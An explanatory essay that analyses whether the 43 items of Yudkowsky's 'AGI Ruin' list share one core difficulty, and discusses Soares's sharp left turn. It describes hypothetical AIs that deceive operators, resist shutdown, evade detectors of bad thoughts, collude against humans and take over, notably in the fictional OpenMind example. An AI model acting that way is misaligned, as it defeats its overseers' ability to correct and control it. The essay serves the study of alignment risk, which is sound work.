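# Do pessimist lists of lethal AI alignment problems describe one core difficulty or many separable problems?

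## What is on the list, and what would it mean for its items to share one core?

AI alignment is the work of getting an artificial intelligence to pursue what its makers intend. A spam filter that deletes only spam is a simple example of an aligned system. Most of the worry in the field is about a much more capable kind of system, artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023), a survey of 51 experts, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Pessimists usually picture a system well above that threshold, one that can master physics or bioengineering largely by itself and could defeat humanity if it tried.

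The pessimists' best-known document is *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022. Yudkowsky is a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment research groups. His list gives 43 numbered reasons, or "lethalities", to expect that AGI will kill everyone if people build it on anything like the present path. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a post from 2026, still uses the list as the baseline for counting progress. The 43 reasons might describe 43 separate problems, one problem seen from 43 sides, or something in between, and the answer affects what researchers should work on.

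Yudkowsky tried several times to write an organised account and failed, partly because readers have different ideas about why AGI would be survivable, and some get upset when he does not start with theirs. He published what he calls a "poorly organized list of individual rants" because the alternative was publishing nothing. The number and order of the items are therefore weak evidence about how the problems relate. Two neighbouring items may make the same point at different levels of generality, and one item may contain several points.

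*Summary of "AGI Ruin"* regroups the list's points because its writer found the original longer and less organised than they would have liked. MIRI hosts a version that has a later preamble, changes "pivotal act" to "pivotal use" in items 6 and 7, and presents the last seven items as unnumbered prose. Item numbers below are those of the 2022 original.

Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success. He would accept a powerful AGI that carries out some huge engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for proofs of safety or for an AI that shares human values exactly. He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in avoiding near-certain extinction, and that a developer who managed that could probably reduce the risk of killing everyone to below 5% with slightly more effort. Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, uses the same threshold for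 success in *A central AI alignment problem*. Neither says that alignment is impossible. Yudkowsky writes that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He argues that we have no such textbook and will not get to learn its contents by repeated failure.

The whole list assumes two ideas, which the original takes as known and MIRI's preamble explains. *Orthogonality* is the claim that intelligence can serve almost any goal. For example, the search that finds a chess program's best moves would find its worst ones if someone reversed the sign of the score. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that most goals give an agent reason to survive, gain resources and avoid being changed. An AI that wants only to make paperclips has no grudge against people, but it could use their atoms for paperclips, and they might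 switch it off. Together the two ideas make alignment necessary, but they do not show that it is hard. The 43 items are meant to show that.

### The items

Items 1 to 9 describe the situation. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, and Yudkowsky expects that human ability will not be a limit in other fields either (item 1). An AI far more intelligent than humans could gain physical power through ordinary means such as sending emails and hiring people (item 2). Item 3 concerns the *first critical try*, the first time anyone runs an AI able to kill everyone. If that try fails, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. Engineers face a milder version of this problem with a space probe, because they can test every part on the ground but cannot fly out to repair it.

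He argues that waiting does not help because chips and know-how spread. Two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others can too (item 4), and a developer who builds only weak, safe systems does not stop them (item 5). Somebody therefore has to carry out a *pivotal act*, a large action, done with an aligned AI, that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned one (item 6). His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips AI runs on, which he offers as a slight overestimate of the power required, not as a recommendation. No AI weak enough to be safe could carry out such an act (item 7), and abilities learned for wanted tasks carry over to unwanted ones (item 8). The developer therefore has to run a system that could kill everyone and rely on its design to prevent that (item 9).

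Items 10 to 15 are about the gap between training and use. Developers train a model by letting it act, scoring the result and adjusting the model. They cannot do this with actions that would kill the people doing the scoring (item 10), so training has to happen in safe situations and the good behaviour has to carry over to dangerous ones. This gap is called *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in a system's training and those it meets later, as when a car that learned to drive in Arizona meets snow. The AI also cannot practise the pivotal act many times (item 11). Becoming smarter is itself a shift, because it opens options that a weaker system never had (item 12). Some problems, with deception as the main example, may stay hidden until late (item 13) or until the AI can overpower its makers (item 14), and a fast jump in ability could bring many of them out together (item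 15).

Soares calls one version of that jump the *sharp left turn*. The Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* page defines it as a scenario in which an AI's capabilities generalise across many domains during training but its earlier alignment properties do not. In Soares's example, developers train an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games, and conclude that it accepts being shut down. Later it gains abilities far outside its training and starts to avoid shutdown.

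The technical middle of the list, items 16 to 24, requires distinguishing two places where training can go wrong. *Outer alignment* means that the training signal rewards the right thing. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* illustrates a failure of this with a cleaning robot whose task is to see no mess, which it can achieve by closing its eye. Items 18 to 20 describe other outer alignment problems: an AI can seize or fake a reward signal, the signal covers only what sensors register, and human raters make predictable mistakes. *Inner alignment* means that the trained system pursues what the signal rewarded. Yudkowsky's example of failure is that natural selection favoured only passing on genes, yet the humans it produced invented contraception (items 15 and 16). In item 17 he makes the broader claim that nobody has a general method for putting a chosen inner property into a system or for checking that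 it is there.

In items 21 and 22 he contrasts beliefs with goals. Wrong beliefs lead to failed predictions, which help correct them. Nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal that happens to score well in training, so he expects capabilities to generalise further than alignment. Item 23 is about *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let its operators correct it or shut it down. A robot sent to fetch coffee cannot do so once it is switched off, which gives it a reason to resist, whatever the errand. MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would allow its own shutdown without seeking it. Item 24 sets out two routes to a safe AGI. One is to build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, and let it act without a veto. The other is to build a corrigible AI whose goals are imperfect. He thinks both are out of reach "for two different sets of reasons",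 which fits badly with the idea that everything on the list has one source.

Items 25 to 33 are about seeing inside the system. A modern AI is an enormous collection of numbers, and nobody can tell from them whether it is planning to kill us (item 25). Finding such a plan in a medium-strength system would not show anyone how to build a stronger system without one (item 26). If developers train a model until a detector of bad thoughts stops flagging any, they get partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect (item 27). People cannot foresee all the consequences of plans made by something smarter than they are (items 28 to 30), and they cannot rely on its behaviour when it has reason to deceive them (item 31). They also cannot expect it to think like a person just because it was trained on human words (items 32 and 33).

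A closely related problem is *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which means getting an AI to report what it knows when humans cannot check the answer. For example, an AI guard might know that a thief has put a photograph in front of the security camera, while the owner sees only a picture of a safe room. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano says that a report on ELK by the Alignment Research Center, which he founded, describes at least ten difficulties as severe as those on the list. He estimates that about half of them overlap with the list.

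Yudkowsky next rejects three fallback schemes: a balance of power among many superintelligences (item 34), setting AIs to check one another (item 35) and sealing an AI in a box (item 36). He expects the AIs to make deals that leave humans out, and the guards of the box to be its weak point. From item 37 to the end, he criticizes the people involved. He thinks newcomers are too optimistic, researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, and nobody has a plan that holds up on first inspection. These complaints could all be true of a field working on an easy problem, so they are little evidence about whether the technical difficulties have one source. Christiano says the list contains about 20 technical difficulties.

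### Three meanings of "one core"

A *core difficulty* is a problem from which other listed problems follow, or whose solution would remove them. Problems are *separable* if people can study and solve each one without first solving the others, like a car's brakes and its headlights. People use "core" to make at least three different claims.

The first, logical claim is that the other items follow from the core statement. The second, causal claim is that one mechanism produces the failures. *Emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to broad bad behaviour, is the kind of phenomenon that would support a causal claim. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code may then also give malicious advice about matters unrelated to code. It is natural to suspect that one fault causes both behaviours. The third, remedial claim is that one solution would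 remove all the problems, whatever their origin.

Several problems might share one core because they have the same cause, because one remedy fixes them all, or because one general claim implies each of them. A damp house shows how these senses differ. Suppose a leaking roof has rotted a beam and shorted the fuse box. The two failures have one cause, but "the roof leaks" does not imply that the fuse box is dead, since that also depends on where the fuse box is. Repairing the roof now would fix neither failure, though repairing it a year ago would have prevented both, so whether removing a cause solves the problems can depend on timing. Now suppose the cellar floods from a burst pipe, rain and groundwater. The three causes are unrelated, but one good pump deals with all the water. Finally, "every room is wet" implies that the kitchen is wet, but it is not what made the kitchen wet, and knowing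 it does not help a plumber fix the problem.

Item 3 of Yudkowsky's list is that humanity does not get unlimited retries. With them, he writes, humanity would find out within a hundred years which ideas work. Retries would therefore remedy almost everything else he lists. But the lack of retries does not cause human raters to make mistakes, and nobody could deduce from it that they do.

Soares holds that one difficulty, that capabilities generalise better than alignment, lies "slightly upstream" of the problems of directing an AGI and keeping it corrigible. Christiano takes the claims one at a time and thinks that any one of several hopes for alignment might be enough. Yudkowsky's text supports more than one reading. He attributes most of the lethality to having to get alignment right on the first critical try (item 3) and calls the gap between capabilities and alignment "the central result"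 (item 21), but he still presents 43 reasons without ranking them.

One way to test whether the items share one core is to suppose that somebody has solved one difficulty, then check which items on the list keep their force. An item keeps its force if it still gives a reason to expect that everyone dies, which is a stronger condition than still being true. This *removal test* is this reference's own tool, and none of the three writers proposes it.

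If someone invented a transparency tool that correctly reported, in plain English, what any AI was planning, item 25 would no longer apply. Item 31 would remain true, because an AI could still behave deceptively, but it would matter much less, because operators would no longer have to judge by behaviour. Item 26, which Yudkowsky wrote for exactly this case, would still hold, because operators who could read the murderous plan would still not know how to build a powerful system without one, and a less careful competitor might go ahead anyway. Item 4, on the spread of chips and know-how, would be unaffected.

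Item 27 is harder to judge. It no longer applies if the tool stays correct even for an AI that has trained against it, but it still applies if the tool works only on AIs that have never done so. The result depends on how much the imagined solution includes. Supposing "a method that makes any AI safe in all circumstances" would remove nearly every technical item, but only because it assumes the answer. The test is therefore informative only when the imagined solution covers exactly one named difficulty.

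It also bears more directly on the remedial claim than on the other two. If an item remains, the supposed solution was not enough to deal with it, though the two problems may still share a cause, as the beam and the fuse box did. If several items are solved together, they may share a cause, or one remedy may work on problems with separate causes.

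## Which items does the list itself derive from others?

Many of items 1 to 36 rely on other items, though none cites another by number in either Yudkowsky's original or MIRI's edited version. Yudkowsky often gives one item's claim as a reason for another, or opens an item with "more generally" and broadens the point he has just made. In the table below, a connection is "stated" if it is explicit in an item's wording and "inferred" if it is this report's own reading. This section omits items 37 to 43, which are about the people in the field.

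| Item | Draws on | Connection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | Others will build the strong system that a cautious developer does not | Stated |
| 6 | 4, 5 | The pivotal act has to stop those others | Stated |
| 7 | 6 | No weak AI can carry out such an act | Stated |
| 9 | 6, 7 | An AI that can carry it out is not safe through weakness | Stated |
| 9 | 8 | Skill at the wanted task brings skill at unwanted ones | Inferred |
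| 10 | 3 | Failure at a dangerous level is fatal, so training has to happen below it | Stated |
| 11 | 7 | A task that an AI could practise cheaply and safely would be a weak pivotal act | Stated |
| 11 | 10 | Same conclusion, reached from cost instead of safety | Stated |
| 12–15 | 10 | Describe what the move to dangerous conditions brings | Partly stated |
| 13 | 31 | Problems that come after deception may stay hidden | Inferred |
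| 16, 17 | 10 | The harm comes in situations unlike training | Stated |
| 17 | 16 | Generalises it | Stated |
| 19 | 18 | Generalises it | Stated |
| 20 | 18 | Both concern a signal that departs from what people want | Inferred |
| 22 | 21 | A second argument for the same conclusion | Stated |
| 24 | 23 | One of its two routes fails for the reason in 23 | Stated |
| 24 | 3, 22 | Uses the single try and the "core" of general intelligence | Stated |
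| 26 | 4 | A less careful rival runs the dangerous system anyway | Stated |
| 30 | 7 | A plan that people could fully check would be a weak pivotal act | Stated |
| 34, 35 | 3 | Close off one way around the single try | Inferred |

### The chain that starts with item 4

The longest chain of derived items begins with the spread of chips and know-how. Yudkowsky argues in item 4 that the time limit remains even if every powerful developer refrains from building AGI, because as hardware and software improve, weaker and weaker groups become able to build it. Only a complete worldwide halt to both kinds of progress would remove the limit. It follows that a safe but weak system does not solve the problem (item 5) and that somebody has to stop the other developers (item 6).

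In item 7, he argues that no AI weak enough to be safe could stop every other AGI project. If people could already do this themselves, they would not need to wait for AI. Otherwise, they need a system that can work out things they can't, and he thinks no such system is safe merely because it is weak. He adds that people have looked for a counterexample and found none.

The second half of the dilemma has a gap. AlphaZero finds Go moves that no human would find, but it threatens nobody, so item 7 also needs the claim that an AI able to stop every rival project must have skills broad enough to kill everyone. That is plausible for burning all GPUs, which Yudkowsky thinks would take nanotechnology. It is less obvious for acts that work through persuasion. He considers one such act, deploying GPT-4 on Twitter to improve public debate, and replies that it would not stop a rival laboratory from destroying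 the world six months later.

Items 9, 11 and 30 depend on the claim that no weak pivotal act exists. If somebody named one, item 30 would fail, because people could check the plan before using it. Item 9 would also fail, because nobody would have to run a system that could kill everyone. Item 11 would lose its main premise.

However, item 11 also contains an argument that does not follow from item 7. In item 10, Yudkowsky argues that alignment has to carry over to new situations because training must be safe. Item 11 adds a second reason, which is that training must also be practical to repeat many times. Even if a developer could safely practise a pivotal act such as burning all GPUs, they could not make a thousand failed attempts, because people would notice.

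### Inner and outer alignment

Items 17 and 19 each generalize the item before it. In item 16 Yudkowsky claims that training hard on an exact target does not produce a system that pursues that target in new situations. In item 17 he extends this claim to every inner property. A full solution to 17 would also solve 16, because "pursues its training target" is one such property. Solving 16 would not be enough to solve 17, because developers might learn to make an AI pursue its exact training target and still not know how to make it honest.

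Items 18 and 19 are related in much the same way. A reward signal that no AI could seize or fake would solve item 18 but not item 19, because the signal would still be computed from sensor readings, and Yudkowsky argues that no pattern on a webcam guarantees that the world outside its view is safe.

Neither pair reduces to the other. Yudkowsky in effect runs the removal test, and by his account solving either problem would leave the other unsolved. In item 18 he supposes that an AI has become perfectly inner-aligned to its reward signal and concludes that it would still kill everyone, since it could get the reward by deceiving or replacing the people who give it. In item 16 he supposes that an AI is trained on an exact loss function (the formula that scores a system during training) and concludes that the AI would still not pursue it.

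He does the same in item 20. The most accurate model of human ratings includes the raters' errors, so a better learner copies those errors more faithfully. This happens even if the AI tampers with nothing, so a tamper-proof signal would not fix the problem. Perfect inner alignment would not fix it either, because it would only make the AI pursue the mistaken ratings more exactly.

### Why "sufficient on its own" does not mean independent

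Yudkowsky writes that item 16 is "sufficient on its own" to defeat whole categories of naive proposals, and he says something similar of item 10. But an item can be enough to defeat a proposal and still share a cause with other items, just as a dead fuel pump is enough to stop a car even if the same electrical fault also disabled the headlights. These remarks therefore don't show that the items are separate problems.

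Item 16 is also sufficient only against plans that assume an AI trained hard on some simple concept will end up wanting exactly that. It does not defeat plans without this assumption, but the other items still apply to them.

The problem in item 16 is dangerous only in combination with the one in item 10, because it concerns "distribution-shifted environments". If an AI never met a situation unlike its training, it would not matter much whether it pursued the target or merely behaved as though it did. Yudkowsky makes the same qualification in item 17, where he writes that the lack of inner control is a problem when people try to generalise beyond the training situations. So an item can be enough to make a proposal fail even if it depends partly on another item.

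Two items can also defeat the same proposal. A plan to train a model on examples of kind behaviour and then put it in charge of nanotechnology faces both items 10 and 16, and would still fail if only one were fixed. Such overlap makes a long list feel stronger than its parts, but it is weak evidence about whether the parts have separate sources.

### Three places where most of the danger comes from

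Yudkowsky names several main sources of danger. They include the need to succeed on the first critical try (item 3) and the "central result" about capabilities and alignment (item 21). He also writes that "a huge amount of lethality" comes from the need for alignment to carry over from safe conditions to dangerous ones (item 10). MIRI's preamble traces the danger to orthogonality, instrumental convergence and "alignment difficulty", and nearly the whole technical part of the list falls under the last of these.

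Items 3, 10 and 21 are different kinds of claim. Item 3 is about the consequences of a mistake. It would be true of any project that nobody could repeat, and it assumes nothing about how AI works. Item 10 is a restriction on method, because developers have to train a system where errors are survivable and then use it where they are not. Item 21 is a prediction about what learning produces, and evidence about trained systems could count against it.

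They also fit together into one argument. Mistakes at a dangerous level are fatal, so training has to happen below that level and good behaviour has to carry over to it. According to item 21, it will not. If alignment carried over as well as capabilities do, item 10 would describe a harmless fact about how people train AI. If failures were survivable, developers could train on the dangerous cases directly. When a problem depends on several conditions holding together, it can be true of each condition that most of the problem comes from it. If a roofer without a harness slips on ice and falls to his death, both the ice and the missing harness caused it, and there is no sensible way to assign each a percentage.

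*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) separates items 3 and 10. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a first critical try, since you would not learn from the mistake if the water contained deadly poison, but this is no cause for worry because poison is so unlikely. People have also succeeded at hard things on the first try, such as landing on the moon, after learning enough in lower-stakes settings to be fairly confident. The single try is frightening only if developers *cannot* learn enough in safer settings, and Carlsmith calls the claim that they cannot "importantly separable" from the single try itself.

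Yudkowsky now makes a similar separation. His *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (4 May 2026) describes two lost spacecraft (ASI is artificial superintelligence). In 1982, engineers sent one of them, the Viking 1 lander, a software update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the code that pointed the antenna, so no later update could reach the lander. This is a small-scale example of item 3, because the error destroyed the means of correcting errors.

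The Mars Observer probably exploded because fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked and built up over eleven months in zero gravity. Ground tests could not have reproduced those conditions exactly, a problem closer to item 10. Yudkowsky names the two problems separately, as a curse of inaccessibility and a curse of novelty. He also calls the need to generalise from survivable experiments "one of the several fundamental difficulties", which suggests he thinks there is more than one.

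A commenter on the 2026 post defines a one-shot problem as a try that is both likely to kill humanity and very unlike all previous tries. Under that definition, "the first critical try" already includes the novelty that item 10 is about. Some of the disagreement over whether item 3 is the core difficulty may arise because some people include that novelty in the phrase and others don't.

### Item 13 and the problems that come late

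Items 12 to 15 describe what the move to dangerous conditions would bring. Item 12, the mildest, is that a problem may not show up in weaker systems, or may return after a first patch suppressed it.

In item 13 Yudkowsky tries to estimate how many problems are like this. His example is an AI that deliberately changes its outward behaviour to look more aligned. He supposes that each alignment problem of superintelligence naturally first appears at some point as systems get stronger. With nothing else to go on, he guesses that deception is the median problem in this order. If that guess is right, around half of the problems first appear after deception does.

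The "half" comes from the definition of a median, not from measurement. If deception is equally likely to fall anywhere in a sequence of *n* problems, the expected number of problems after it is (*n* − 1)/2. With 21 problems that is 10, but the true number could be anything from 0 to 20. The estimate also counts a trivial problem the same as a fatal one. Evidence about when deception appears should change the estimate. If deception appeared unusually early, more than half of the problems would still be ahead.

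Yudkowsky does not explain in item 13 why deception makes a good marker, but item 31 suggests a reason. Once operators can no longer trust an AI's behaviour, they may not see whatever else goes wrong. This holds only if the AI deceives well. Sam Marks, in a comment that readers of the 2026 post quote, suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they can do it competently, which would give people some chances to iterate. If so, more of the other problems would come after deception first appears, but people could catch it and study it while the systems were still weak. Christiano also disputes item 13.

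The natural response to item 13 is to deliberately produce the late problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky agrees that this helps to the extent that developers foresee all the problems (or a larger set that includes them), manage to produce them, and find solutions that still work on the real versions. The last requirement repeats item 10, because a solution found in the laboratory has to work outside it. So this response works only if developers already have an answer to item 10.

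Item 14 is the extreme case, because an AI cannot seriously weigh an opportunity to kill and replace its programmers until it has one. Developers can stage an imitation and train against the bad response, but Yudkowsky expects this to produce incoherent local patches that would break inside a superintelligence. He adds that the developers would also have no experience with the real situation, so their methods might fail too.

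Item 15 adds a claim about speed that does not follow from item 10. If abilities grew slowly, late problems might arrive one at a time, leaving time to deal with each. Yudkowsky thinks fast gains are likely. To support the idea that they break many things at once, he cites the history of human intelligence, in which contraception and much else came in one late burst. He also draws on human evolution in items 16, 21 and 22. The four items therefore share evidence even where none implies another, and a reader who rejects the comparison with evolution has reason to doubt all four.

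### Removing the first critical try

The first critical try looks like the strongest item on the removal test, and Yudkowsky more or less concedes the result when he grants that a century of unlimited retries would be enough. With unlimited retries, training would still fail to install the intended goals, raters would still make mistakes, and some problems would still appear late, but these would be difficult engineering problems that somebody eventually solved. Item 10 would become false, since developers could run the dangerous system, see what it did and adjust it.

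But this thought experiment removes two limits, since it gives people both unlimited tries and a century in which to use them. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* lists limited time and a single chance as separate constraints, and Yudkowsky also separates them in item 4. He imagines a deadline with unlimited safe retries on the full-powered system, and then a single try with unlimited time. He writes that either would be a "terrifically humanity-threatening" challenge by historical standards.

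A comment on the 2026 post uses an asteroid heading for Earth to show the difference between a time limit and a critical try. The asteroid is a time limit if people can send a mission, see what it did and send another. If their only defence is a shield close to Earth, which they cannot test until the asteroid hits it, they face a critical try.

A fair removal test would lift the single-try limit but keep the deadline. The technical items would then lose much of their force, but probably not all of it. Even if one developer could retry safely, a rival's failure would not be safe, and according to item 4 there would be several rivals within two years. Yudkowsky does not say how likely extinction would be in this case, but his description, "humanity-threatening", is weaker than the near-certain death he predicts with both limits in place.

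The result is also somewhat trivial, because removing the consequences of failure makes every failure survivable, whatever caused it. A parachutist with unlimited lives need not fear a torn canopy or tangled lines, but these are still two faults that need separate repairs. The reverse test gives a similar result. If somebody solved every technical item and left item 3 alone, there would still be a first critical try, but it would be about as worrying as the bottle of water.

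Nobody can provide a retry after a failed critical try, so the closest thing to a remedy would be avoiding critical tries altogether. Carlsmith asks how far that is possible. He ties the critical try to a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying. He thinks people may be able to keep any single AI from having this advantage, and should try to. It is harder to keep a group of AIs from having it together, because people will probably rely on some powerful AIs to restrain others. It is harder still to rule out a disaster in which many AIs seize power over a short period without coordinating, perhaps because a war has made all their attempts more likely to succeed.

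Items 34 and 35 therefore support the argument in a way that Yudkowsky does not spell out in 2022. If AIs make deals with each other that leave humans out, then dividing power among many AIs still leaves a critical try. *Irretrievability* adds that a balance among superintelligences is itself a plan that people would have to get right the first time.

### How many groups remain

Suppose each item joins one group only, along with the item it draws on most. The stated links then turn 36 items into six groups and 14 items that stay single. The groups are:

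- the race to build AGI and the need for a powerful act to end it (4–7, 9, 11, 26, 30)
- the single try and the move from safe to dangerous conditions (3, 10, 12–15)
- the failure of training to install a chosen inner goal (16, 17)
- the gap between the reward signal and the world (18, 19)
- capabilities that generalise further than alignment (21, 22)
- the choice between an AI that wants exactly the right thing and a corrigible one (23, 24)

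The remaining items can be grouped by inference. Item 8 belongs with the race, and item 20 with the reward signal. The other twelve form three more groups by subject: superhuman power (1, 2), the difficulty of seeing into an AI or checking its work (25, 27–29, 31–33), and schemes for containing AIs (34–36). That leaves nine groups.

Yudkowsky's own regrouping of the list in *Irretrievability* is looser, but it also contains several problems rather than one. He separates "fundamental obstacles", such as not getting what you train for, from "curses" that make any project harder, such as novelty and speed.

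The count of nine assumes that each item belongs to only one group. Several items link groups. Item 11 connects the race to the move into dangerous conditions, the problems in items 16 and 17 cause harm only after that move, and item 24 uses both the single try and the core of general intelligence from item 22. If such links are enough to merge groups, five of the six stated groups become one, and only items 18 and 19 stay outside it.

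## What is the sharp left turn, and how much of the list does it explain?

Among the nine groups, items 21 and 22 are the most plausible source of the others. Soares wrote a post about their conclusion soon after the list appeared. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review, describes the post as elaborating on something already in the list. Soares adds a more detailed mechanism and a claim about which other problems follow from it.

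### Why skills would spread further than goals

An AI has to work out what its surroundings are like, how to learn more about them and what its actions will do. In item 21, Yudkowsky argues that such questions have something close to a single right answer. He says failed predictions lead to corrections in both an AI's beliefs and the way it forms them. In item 22, he adds that a relatively simple structure explains why complicated minds work, and that this is why general intelligence exists rather than just many unrelated special-purpose tricks.

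Yudkowsky needs both points to conclude that an AI will become good at things nobody trained it to do. If training corrected errors but there were no simple structure to find, an AI would have to learn each field separately, and skill at chemistry would not help it much with engineering. Even if the structure existed, the AI might never find it unless training corrected its errors.

Soares describes the structure as a well that systems slide into. Systems learn the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from many different training tasks, and he compares these lessons to arithmetic. When four people pool their apples and share them out, arithmetic determines how many each person gets, and the same laws hold for pears or coins. Similarly, an AI that learns to plan lorry routes, prove theorems and win strategy games keeps meeting the same problems of prediction and planning.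 It does not have to slide far before it can do impressive things. Humans are better than chimpanzees at an enormous variety of tasks, although Soares does not think human reasoning is close to the bottom of the well.

The structure leaves open what the AI is trying to achieve, which Soares calls a "free parameter". Similarly, a satnav's map leaves open the destination. A driver who ends up in a field finds out that the map is wrong, but even a perfect map won't correct a wrongly entered address. In item 21, Yudkowsky argues that many different goals are stable, meaning that an agent with one of them would keep it after thinking it over. Training can rule out goals that lead to bad behaviour on the training tasks, but it cannot distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour there and different behaviour elsewhere.

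A commenter on Soares's post compares capabilities to the Grand Canyon and human values to a teacup. Something that lands anywhere in the canyon rolls to the bottom, but the teacup is very hard to hit. The commenter grants that human values may also have a slope around them, so an AI that started close enough would get closer, which leaves the question of how wide that slope is.

The argument so far explains why an AI might have the wrong goal, but not why its existing good behaviour would break down. Soares attributes that breakdown to instrumental convergence, because a trained habit of accepting shutdown conflicts with whatever the agent is trying to do. He expects the habit to disappear, much as a memorised mistake in arithmetic does once a pupil understands addition. In item 24, Yudkowsky similarly compares making an AI corrigible to getting a system that understands arithmetic to answer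 555 to 222 + 222. The system might give that answer in training, but it would probably stop when it met very different problems.

Directing an AI and keeping it corrigible therefore fail for different reasons, even within this one argument. General intelligence doesn't push an AI toward making diamonds or strawberries, so a developer who wants strawberries has to supply that goal. But it does push an AI to resist shutdown, so a developer who wants the AI to accept shutdown has to overcome that pressure. A better method of supplying goals might help with directing the AI and do little for corrigibility.

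A reviewer of Soares's post describes how training itself could replace a good goal with a bad one, a mechanism the reviewer thinks many readers missed. Early in training, a network may be a loose collection of rules of thumb that together do roughly what the developers want. Training favours better performance, and a single coherent planner might perform better. But the planner would store its goal differently from the rules of thumb, and selecting for performance does not ensure that the new goal matches the old one. This is a hypothesis rather than a finding about real networks, and the reviewer admits to not having worked on the problem or understanding it well.

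### What happens at the turn

Soares expects that one team's AI will eventually start to work well in domains far outside its training. He thinks it will master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less single-handedly, probably without being explicitly trained for its most skilled feats. This is the sharp left turn, and he predicts that the AI's alignment will fail at the same time. Like Yudkowsky, he argues mainly by analogy with human evolution.

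Soares uses the turn to mean something like an AI's intelligence becoming "general enough to be dangerous". He thinks an AI could get there by rewriting its own code, but it wouldn't have to, since humans cannot redesign their own brains and still easily outstrip other animals. In his follow-up post, he adds that many of the gains may come from outside the training process, since much of what modern humans can do is stored in culture and textbooks, not in genes.

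Vika, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, break the idea into three claims:

- capabilities generalise to many domains
- alignment techniques that worked earlier fail during this transition
- humans cannot intervene to prevent the transition or align the system through it.

They treat two further claims as optional: that capabilities in different domains all generalise at the same time, and that they do so suddenly. Either would make the scenario more dangerous, but the argument about goals depends on neither, so it does not require a very sharp turn.

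They also suggest concrete ways capabilities could outrun training. An AI with a memory might write documents to itself until its accumulated knowledge reached a critical point, after which safeguards that had seemed to work would stop working. A sudden change could also happen if an AI gained a skill whose absence had been holding back many others. For example, if an AI came to understand how it is trained and deployed, it could use this knowledge in its plans and so make much better use of abilities it already had.

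### OpenMind's mistake

In Soares's video-game example, a fictional company called OpenMind develops an AI that learns to let designated characters remove it from games and to pursue an objective that the operators describe in English. The AI refrains from strip-mining in Minecraft, which OpenMind counts as training for low impact. It answers moral questions, such as whether to poison the operator's opponent, just as well as other questions. OpenMind concludes that it got lucky and that alignment was easy.

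OpenMind has also trained the AI to stop wishfully convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely. After the turn, this training still works, but the shutdown training does not, and the AI wants to deceive the operators when that is useful.

OpenMind could not have known from what it saw before the turn which lesson would last. As an AI becomes more capable, it has more reason to keep the lesson about wishful thinking, because underestimating danger makes it worse at whatever it is trying to do. It also has more reason to drop the lesson about shutdown, because letting people switch it off makes it worse at that too.

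Another reason the moral questions mislead OpenMind is that knowing the right answer is a capability. A con artist also has to know what an honest person would say. Soares expects AIs to improve on various alignment tests before the turn, and thinks this will create a false sense of security.

The story explains the mechanism but is not evidence for it. It assumes that the AI learned to accept shutdown as a habit, separate from its goal. If training had instead produced a goal that included staying under the operators' control, greater capability would make the AI better at doing so. The story does not show which of these outcomes training tends to produce.

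### The strawberry problem

Yudkowsky's *strawberry problem* is to get an AI to place two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cellular but not the molecular level, and then do nothing else. It combines the two challenges that Soares traces to the generalisation problem: directing a capable AGI towards a chosen objective and keeping it corrigible.

Copying a strawberry cell by cell is far beyond present technology, so the AI has to be very capable. If it copies the strawberry rather than doing something else, the developers have managed to direct it. If it then stops, it is either corrigible or very well aligned with a subtle human idea of inaction. An AI whose goal is exactly the right strawberries could still fail to stop. It might guard the plate against anyone who could disturb them, or keep building better instruments to check that they match.

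In his follow-up, Soares separates the two challenges by imagining an easier problem, building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Developers would still have to direct it towards a concept of their choosing, but they would not need it to be corrigible. "Diamond" is also a simpler concept than "strawberry". He would regard success as an enormous advance, although the AI would presumably kill us to use our atoms. Similarly, he argues that if developers built an AI that kept aiming at truth-telling after the turn, they would still have to make it corrigible, "on pain of extinction".

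Directing an AI also involves more than one problem. The alignment wiki Arbital's page *identify goal concept* isolates the problem of telling an AI what a strawberry is, so that it does not bring a fake that looks like one on a webcam. The page sets aside larger problems, such as identifying every harmful effect of a plan. Even an AI that understands exactly what a strawberry is may not pursue strawberries after the turn, and Soares's argument is about that later failure.

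Some readers doubt that the strawberry problem is a good test of alignment. One commenter suspects that even an aligned AI would fail it, because 1.8 people die each second and an AI that cared about them would not want to stand by. Another proposes the Wozniak test, in which a simple robot enters a random home and makes coffee with the tools it finds there. Someone replies by pointing out that this robot could be dramatically less intelligent and that people can easily understand and check what it does, and prefers the strawberry problem because it seems similar in kind to the most promising pivotal acts.

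The commenter who worries about the 1.8 deaths has a point, but it mainly shows that the strawberry problem tests only one of the two routes in item 24, building a limited, corrigible AI. An AI built by the other route, to want exactly what humanity wants on reflection, might refuse to stop, and might be right to refuse. Soares recommends something close to the corrigible route for the first AGIs, which he would aim at simple goals that end the period of acute risk.

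### How much Soares claims

Soares calls the generalisation problem "one of the most central" technical challenges of alignment, and thinks every viable plan will probably have to deal with it. He places it only "slightly upstream" of the two challenges in the strawberry problem. In his follow-up he writes that solutions to it are "necessary but not sufficient", and he endorses work on other real problems. He claims much less than people who treat every item on the list as a facet of the sharp left turn.

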